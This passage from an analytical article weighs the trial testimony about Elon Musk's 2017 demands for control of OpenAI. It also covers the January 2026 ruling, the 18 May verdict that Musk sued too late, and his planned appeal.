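Musk told the jury that he "was not averse to a small for-profit" provided that it funded the nonprofit and "the tail didn't wag the dog", as Lopatto and Robertson recorded in *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* (2026). He said he knew about the early talks but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026).

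"Small" is hard to reconcile with what Musk asked for at the time. In September 2017 he was planning for a board that might be "deciding the fate of the world". A company that important would probably have been much larger than the charity that owned part of it.

Musk gave two reasons for wanting more than the others. He called an equal split "unfair" when one founder was "providing all the money", and said in Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* that "initial control would make sense" for the same reason. He also said a larger stake would help him keep OpenAI on a course he considered safe. The funding argument for keeping control would have lost its force once other investors were paying most of the bills, but the safety argument would have grown stronger as OpenAI got closer to AGI.

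When Savitt cross-examined him on 29 April, Musk acknowledged that his plan would at first have given him unilateral power to make decisions. He called this "standard practice", according to live notes by Lopatto and a colleague. He said new investors would soon have insisted on board seats and he would have had to give up control. Musk therefore admitted Brockman's main accusation a week before Brockman made it, and the two men disagreed only about how long Musk's control would have lasted.

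Musk compared the plan to Tesla, where he said his stake had fallen from a majority to about 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). The comparison supports him on the size of his shareholding but not on control, because he still runs Tesla with that smaller stake.

Reports differ on the board Musk described. Ortutay reports that he sought four of seven seats, while Bloomberg Government reports that he would appoint four members of a 12-person board, with one seat for each of the other founders. His four seats and the other founders' seats add up to seven, and his 2017 email proposed a board of seven that would grow to about 12, so Bloomberg Government probably merged the two stages.

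Savitt also got Musk to admit that he had not read all of a four-page term sheet Altman had sent him for the for-profit. Reuters dates it to 31 August 2017, which would put it within days of the walkout. The live notes and The Mendocino Voice (2026) date it to 2018, which is more likely because the term sheet described a company with limits on investors' returns, like the one OpenAI set up in 2019. Musk said he had no objection to such a company in principle. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that when Savitt pressed him the next day, Musk said it depended "on how high the cap is".

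### Why he stopped giving and why he left

Musk said the "final straw" came when the other founders raised concerns about a plan they had already agreed to. He found this "somewhat disingenuous" and concluded that they wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. The 2017 emails support part of this, because Brockman and Sutskever backed out late and admitted that money had influenced them. But they also offered to give up equity to keep Musk involved, which contradicts his conclusion that they wanted to own as much as possible.

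The timing is also awkward for Musk, because the two men backed out in September 2017, months after his last quarterly payment. Savitt asked him whether he had known that stopping the donations would put OpenAI under financial pressure. Musk answered several times that he was losing faith in OpenAI and thought it was going in the wrong direction. He could have been losing faith for months before the two men backed out, but he didn't really answer the question about pressure, which was Brockman's explanation for the missing payments.

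Altman told the jury that losing Musk's donations had left OpenAI in "a very tough position", with very little money to operate. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised slightly less than half of that. Musk had testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense. Both statements could be true, since a charity can pay its essential bills and still be unable to afford the computing it wants.

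Musk and Altman both said Musk left because he had lost confidence, but they gave somewhat different explanations. Musk emphasised his loss of trust in Altman and Brockman. Altman said Musk didn't expect OpenAI to succeed, didn't want to be associated with something "he couldn't control", and wanted to avoid a conflict of interest with his AI work at Tesla. The messages Savitt showed Musk fit Altman's explanation better, because Musk wrote in them about OpenAI's poor prospects and his hopes for Tesla, though they don't rule out distrust.

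Musk described three phases, starting with enthusiasm and moving to a loss of confidence, and said he did not think "these guys are betraying their promise" until late 2022. By his own account, then, he did not leave because anyone had stolen the charity.

### Musk's silence on the August meeting and Mars

Musk finished testifying on 30 April, five days before Brockman told the jury about the August meeting. The live notes on Musk's cross-examination record no questions about that meeting or about whether he had wanted money from OpenAI for a city on Mars. Savitt could have asked about Mars, because OpenAI had been making that claim publicly since December 2024. He may not have asked because he had no document to confront Musk with if Musk denied it.

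Musk made general claims about his temperament, testifying "I don't lose my temper" and "I don't yell at people," according to a Verge article republished by Digitpatrox. He acknowledged that he might have called someone a "jackass" and told Savitt that he "got along with almost everyone almost all the time". In Brockman's story, Musk sits in silence and then storms around a table, which contradicts his claim about his temper but not the one about yelling. Musk testified before Brockman did and probably wasn't thinking of this meeting.

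Musk's lawyers could have called him back to answer Brockman, but the coverage does not mention them doing so. The Information reported that Musk, Altman and Brockman had agreed, at the judge's insistence, not to post about the case during the trial. That explains Musk's public silence until the verdict. He does not appear to have answered either story publicly since. He filed a written reply to OpenAI's counterclaims, which include the $80 billion figure, but it is unclear how he responded to that allegation.

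### Zilis on the options and the sticking point

Musk's lawyers called Zilis as a witness and also represented her. She had ties to both sides. Brockman had once offered her the job of chief operating officer at OpenAI, and she had advised it unpaid for ten hours a week. She later worked for three of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so if she favoured either side in court, it was probably Musk's.

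Zilis said that the founders considered many ways of raising money, some of them crazy, and that the four of them never all agreed on one, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She had set out several structures in an email to Altman, including one that would have turned all of OpenAI, including the nonprofit, into a b-corp and another that would have kept the nonprofit alongside an ordinary company. Musk's condition that the nonprofit come first would have ruled out some of these plans and allowed others.

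Zilis's most useful evidence on control was an email she had sent to Birchall in September 2017, rather than anything she said aloud. She told him that Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk, or anyone else, to have control of OpenAI. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want," she wrote, but the two men were "holding firm on it" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Zilis thought they were wrong and was writing to another of Musk's employees, so she had no reason to make their objection sound more principled than it was. The email is evidence against Molo's suggestion that Brockman's concern about control was a cover for greed.

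Zilis described the end of the talks as a "weird halfway breakup", in which the others accepted the nonprofit but kept their interest in a for-profit. Her account matches the preferences Brockman recorded in his journal and supports Musk's complaint that the others were less committed to the nonprofit than he was led to think. But when Eddy questioned her, Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid creating a for-profit subsidiary. This weakened Musk's case, because Zilis had carried many of the messages in which he might have received such a promise.

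Zilis's memory was a problem for both sides. Some of her answers differed from those in her deposition, and Eddy played videos of her earlier answers. Zilis explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. When asked about a text to Musk on a later Microsoft deal, she said it was "not in my neurons". Her messages from 2017 are better evidence than her recollections, particularly where the messages hurt Musk's case.

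### The attempt to bring Altman to Tesla

After the September talks failed, Musk tried to move the project to Tesla and offered Altman a part in it. He considered making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary or hiring Altman, Brockman and Sutskever for a new AI laboratory at Tesla, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tried to hire OpenAI founders to start AI unit* (2026). Altman would have led the laboratory, and the inducements included a seat on Tesla's board.

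The reports differ on how firm the offer was. Zilis testified that the board seat was "on the table" around late 2017, and Bloomberg's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reported that Musk considered offering it. Robertson and her colleagues wrote that he did offer it. The best evidence is a text in which Teller, who worked for Musk, told Altman that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this". This reads like an offer that depended on a wider deal between OpenAI and Tesla.

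Teller added that Musk was committed to a stronger AI team at Tesla regardless of how the talks about OpenAI turned out. According to The Verge, Altman told the jury that he saw "a lightweight threat in there", meaning that Tesla would go ahead with or without OpenAI. Teller may only have been describing Musk's plans, but Altman's interpretation was reasonable, since a rival run by OpenAI's biggest donor would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and keep staff.

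Molo accused Altman of lying about the Tesla plan, because Altman had said in his deposition that he was not sure whether Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. The inconsistency hurts Altman's credibility, but the evidence for the plan doesn't depend on his memory, because Zilis had brainstormed several versions of it in writing. These included making OpenAI a b-corp subsidiary of Tesla and making Altman the "anchor" of a Tesla AI group. She also had the idea of hiring Hassabis away from DeepMind.

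Zilis also wrote that Tesla would solve the funding problem immediately, and that the others had not understood the "stealth advantage" of "burying this in Tesla". Her emails somewhat support Brockman's claim that Musk meant to keep his AGI work there secret. However, these are her words rather than Musk's, and she doesn't give the reason Brockman attributed to Musk, that shareholders would dislike it.

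The recruitment effort makes Musk's account of losing trust less convincing. He told the jury he had started losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations, yet within months he was trying to hire them. He had also refused to let Altman run a for-profit OpenAI but was willing to have him lead a laboratory at Tesla, where Musk would be his boss. This suggests that Musk's objection in September had more to do with his own position than with Altman's character. He may also have thought that someone he couldn't fully trust was safer as an employee than as an equal partner.

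### Altman's "hair-raising" conversation

Altman testified that Musk's demand for complete control made him "extremely uncomfortable". He said the "particularly hair-raising moment" came when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Musk "said something like" he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

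This is almost certainly the remark about Musk's children that OpenAI had described in January 2026. Altman described it as a tentative answer to someone else's question, so it is weak evidence that Musk planned a dynasty. It is somewhat better evidence about how long Musk expected to be in charge, because if he had thought his control would soon end, he might have answered that the question was unlikely to arise. Altman said his co-founders had asked the question, but the coverage does not report Brockman or Sutskever telling the jury about it.

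Altman also testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control," Altman said, as Quartz (2026) reported. Musk replied with irritation in August 2017 when Zilis passed on the others' request for an "ironclad" limit, which supports Altman's account. Musk later put a plan for a larger board in writing, but his own appointees could have blocked it.

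Altman's claim that Musk had wanted 90% of OpenAI, reported in CTV News' *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*, has less support than some of his others. That split would have left 10% for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and every employee. Musk may have opened with such a figure, but by early September 2017 Zilis was reporting that he wanted 50% to 60%.

Altman and Brockman gave different accounts of Musk's remark about tweeting. Brockman recalled Musk saying that one tweet was all he needed to start another AI company. In Altman's version, Musk said of the proposed company, "If I make one tweet about this, it's instantly worth a ton," according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk sounds threatening in Brockman's version, but in Altman's he is explaining what his fame would add to the company. He may have said both, or one of them may have misremembered the point of a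 single remark. The difference makes it less likely that they had agreed beforehand on what to say.

Altman accepted that Musk was offering a lot of money and "brand value", but said he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya", whose work Musk's proposals undervalued. He testified that Musk later turned down a chance to invest in OpenAI's for-profit, saying he would no longer put money into start-ups he did not control. Zilis's evidence confirms that Musk considered investing, declined and said he was "supportive in spirit", but the coverage does not report her giving his reason.

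### Sutskever, who was in the room

Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and on a majority of the economic interests, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

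He was the best available witness to the August meeting. By Brockman's account, he was there when Musk walked out with his painting. Coverage of his testimony doesn't mention any question about the meeting. Reporters would probably have led with it if he had told the jury that Musk nearly struck Brockman, so he was either not asked or said little of interest. The word "aggressive" described Musk's bargaining and doesn't support the claim of a physical threat.

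OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to ask him about the scene, since a second witness would have made it much more believable. They may have feared that he remembered it as less frightening, or thought it a side issue in a lawsuit about a charity. Musk's lawyers don't seem to have asked him either, and if they had, he might have confirmed the account.

### Where the witnesses agree

The table compares Brockman's main claims with what the others said. "Silent" means the coverage reports no answer from that witness on the point.

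| Brockman's claim | Musk | Zilis | Altman | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk supported a for-profit | Partly: a small one that served the nonprofit | Confirmed that the founders discussed one | Confirmed, if Musk controlled it | Confirmed that he did not object |
| He demanded a majority of the equity | Confirmed | Silent | Confirmed, and said 90% | Confirmed |
| He demanded full control | Confirmed for the early period | Confirmed that control was the sticking point, in a 2017 email | Confirmed, and expected it to last | Confirmed that he insisted on control |
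| He wanted $80 billion for Mars | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| He seemed about to hit Brockman | Silent on the meeting, but denied ever losing his temper | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| He left because he thought OpenAI would fail and preferred Tesla | Partly: he had lost confidence in its leaders | Silent | Confirmed | Silent |

Altman's agreement with Brockman is the weakest support for Brockman's account. They were co-defendants with the same lawyers, and Altman testified a week after Brockman. Altman also had his job to protect, since Musk wanted both men removed from their posts. He has no direct stake in OpenAI but holds an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator.

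Sutskever is a more independent witness because he had turned against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying." He had since left the company, so he had little reason to protect Altman's reputation. But he still held a stake in OpenAI, which The American Bazaar put at about $7 billion, and Musk's lawsuit could have endangered it. He had also co-signed the 2017 email refusing Musk's terms, so he was defending his own decision as well as Brockman's.

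The strongest support for Brockman's account of the demand for control came from Musk and Zilis, who had the most reason to dispute it. Musk admitted that he had sought a majority and initial unilateral power, though the admission could only hurt his lawsuit. Zilis had privately told a colleague that control was what Brockman and Sutskever would not give up. Neither supported Brockman's claim that Musk would have decided for himself when to give up control. The voting rule in Musk's email is better evidence for that claim than anyone's testimony.

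## What the judge and jury decided

Gonzalez Rogers quoted the most awkward parts of Brockman's journal in her order of 15 January 2026, which sent the case to trial almost four months before he testified. The order made no finding against Brockman, although Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made it sound as if it had when he told Bloomberg Government that it confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" to Musk.

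### The January ruling

OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the parties do not genuinely dispute any important fact and the law favours one side. To defeat the request, Musk needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find for him, and the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. She meant only that a jury could find for Musk on this point.

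Her paraphrase of the journal was also harsher than the original. She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed to the nonprofit because that would be "a lie", but he had written that it would prove to be a lie if they were doing a b-corp three months later. Her summary of the 2017 talks favoured Musk too. She wrote that he had insisted throughout that OpenAI "remain" a philanthropic endeavour, which is how his lawyers described the call notes. She left out his demand for a majority of the shares and of the board, which was what the founders had quarrelled about.

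The judge used the journal to decide whether Musk's fraud claim could go to trial. Musk then dropped that claim in April, so the jury did not have to decide whether Brockman had defrauded him. The jurors still saw the journal, as evidence on the remaining claims and on Brockman's honesty.

In March 2025, Musk had failed to persuade Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion while the lawsuit continued. To get that injunction, he had to show that he was likely to win. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not sufficient, and said it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Her two rulings are consistent because a claim that might go either way is too weak for an injunction but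 strong enough for a trial.

### Evidence the jury did not hear

Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers decided what each side could tell the jury. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let OpenAI ask about xAI because Musk's credibility and "potential financial incentives" were at issue. She also allowed questions about his trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017, since it might show how much attention he had paid to the negotiations. But she would not let OpenAI tell jurors that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its conversion. Its witnesses could say only that they had negotiated with the two offices.

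The jurors also never heard about Musk's alleged message that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". According to Bloomberg, Musk had first contacted Brockman about settling, and his message ended, "If you insist, so it will be." OpenAI described the exchange in a court filing late on Sunday 3 May, the night before Brockman took the stand. According to a TechCrunch story republished by AIChief, the filing did not include copies of the texts, so the wording comes from OpenAI.

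Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the message through Brockman's testimony because OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was on the stand. Musk had testified for three days after allegedly sending it, and OpenAI's lawyers could have asked him whether he wrote it and what he meant. Brockman could have told the jury only how he understood it. Another obstacle was that courts usually exclude settlement talks, because people would be less willing to negotiate if their opponents could quote them to a jury.

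The message would have helped Brockman a little, because in it Musk seems to answer a refusal with a threat, as he does in Brockman's account of the August meeting. But a threat to someone's reputation in 2026 is poor evidence that Musk was about to hit Brockman in 2017.

### The verdict of 18 May

The closing arguments were mainly about Altman's honesty. Molo told the jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Eddy answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that none supported Musk. She exaggerated, since some of the 2017 emails help Musk.

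The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The nine jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 a.m. on Monday 18 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They had heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, and they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

The advisory verdict had no legal force until the judge adopted it, which she did immediately. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. She said this was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune reported. The trial's remedies phase had already started, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and the verdict ended it.

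### Why Musk was too late

For each of Musk's claims, the time allowed for suing ran from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. The deadlines differed because the claims had different limits and Musk sued Microsoft later than the others. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* set out the dates from the judge's instructions:

| Claim | Defendants | Musk sued on | Time limit | Cut-off date |
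|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk lost any claim that he knew about, or should have known about, before its cut-off date. The jury found that before 5 August 2021 he knew, or should have known, enough to sue for breach of charitable trust. It did not have to give an exact date. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing.

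The reports differ slightly on why Musk lost his claim against Microsoft. Tom's Hardware wrote that the time limits barred every claim, while Local News Matters wrote that the Microsoft claim failed because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust.

Several events before August 2021 could have put Musk on notice. Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit on 31 August 2018, according to the District Court's January order, which settles a disagreement among news reports about the year. Musk did not reply to it, or to the draft of the public announcement that Altman sent on 6 March 2019. But on 11 March, when the press covered the new company, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest" in the for-profit. In September 2020, the month of his last payment for OpenAI's offices, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's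 lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to that post repeatedly during the trial.

The March 2019 request is probably the most damaging of these, because Musk could not have written it without knowing that OpenAI had a for-profit arm. He answered that he did not know how much of the charity had moved there. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or said that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument.

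In January the judge had thought a jury could accept that argument. But the jurors also had to consider what Musk should have known. Even if they believed he was slow to realise what was happening, they could have found that he should have investigated sooner, because he was a founder who had received the term sheet and was publicly complaining about Microsoft by 2020.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a somewhat awkward case to make, because they argued that Musk had known about his claims for years while denying that any of them were valid.

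### How 2017 could matter to the deadline

OpenAI did not set up its for-profit until 2019, so Musk could not have sued in 2017 over the transfer of the charity's assets. But evidence from that year could show how suspicious he already was. In his deposition, he said he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". He also said he had begun to think that Altman and Brockman really wanted "a closed-source maximum-profit entity". These suspicions gave him good reason to read a term sheet for a for-profit carefully.

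Brockman's testimony could have helped OpenAI on this point, because he described Musk as fully aware that his partners wanted a for-profit. But his journal could have helped Musk, who had some excuse for not looking harder afterwards if Brockman and Altman reassured him in November 2017 while hiding what they wanted. The jurors either rejected that excuse or thought it no longer applied by August 2021.

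Nothing in the verdict shows that Brockman's testimony decided the case. The verdict form includes no reasons, and the judge did not mention him in her reported remarks. The messages from 2018 and 2019 and Musk's own public post could have been enough to support the verdict without Brockman's testimony.

### Questions the court never reached

James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that the "whole thing ended on a calendar." Because Musk had sued too late, the court did not decide:

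- whether his gifts came with conditions and so created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission;
- whether anyone was unjustly enriched, including Brockman through his stake;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach;
- whether OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands" should succeed.

The doctrine of unclean hands lets a court refuse some remedies to a person who has behaved improperly in the same matter. Brockman's account of Musk's demand for control would probably have helped OpenAI most with this defense, because OpenAI could have argued that Musk had tried to take for himself what he accused others of taking. Musk could have answered that negotiating openly for control of a new company is not misconduct.

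No one ruled on whether Brockman told the truth about the August meeting, or on whether Musk wanted OpenAI shares to pay for a city on Mars. The jury could have reached the same verdict whether or not it believed these accounts. The verdict also left open whether Brockman had helped to misuse the charity's assets, as Musk alleged.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

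The court did not decide the merits, as Musk said, but that is not an error in itself, because a court does not have to decide the merits of a claim that came too late. He also said the result created "a precedent to loot charities", but a trial verdict does not bind other courts, and this one did not approve of anything OpenAI had done.

Molo said there were strong grounds for an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said it was "a very rare circumstance" for such a ruling to be open to appeal. Musk would probably do better to argue that the judge made a legal mistake, for example in telling the jury what counted as knowing enough to sue. He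 has not identified such a mistake in his public statements.

Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because a party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the whole case is over, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on the part that has ended. Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal early. It is unclear whether the judge agreed, whether she issued a written final judgment, or whether Musk formally filed the appeal. As of December 2026, there was no reported decision from the Ninth Circuit.

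The rest of the case, including Musk's competition and false advertising claims, was left for a second stage. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that the trial had not made the competition claims any easier to prove, because witnesses had said so much about how intensely AI companies compete. *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reported that on 15 June a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets. That lawsuit did not concern the 2017 talks.

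OpenAI's counterclaims also belong to the second stage, and no ruling on them has been reported. OpenAI accuses Musk of unfair competition and of wrongly interfering with its business relationships. It says he did both through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets, meaning the $97.4 billion offer he led in 2025. Its lawyers retold the 2017 quarrel in the counterclaims, including the $80 billion for Mars, but the accusations are mainly about what Musk did years later. A court could therefore decide them without settling what he wanted in 2017.
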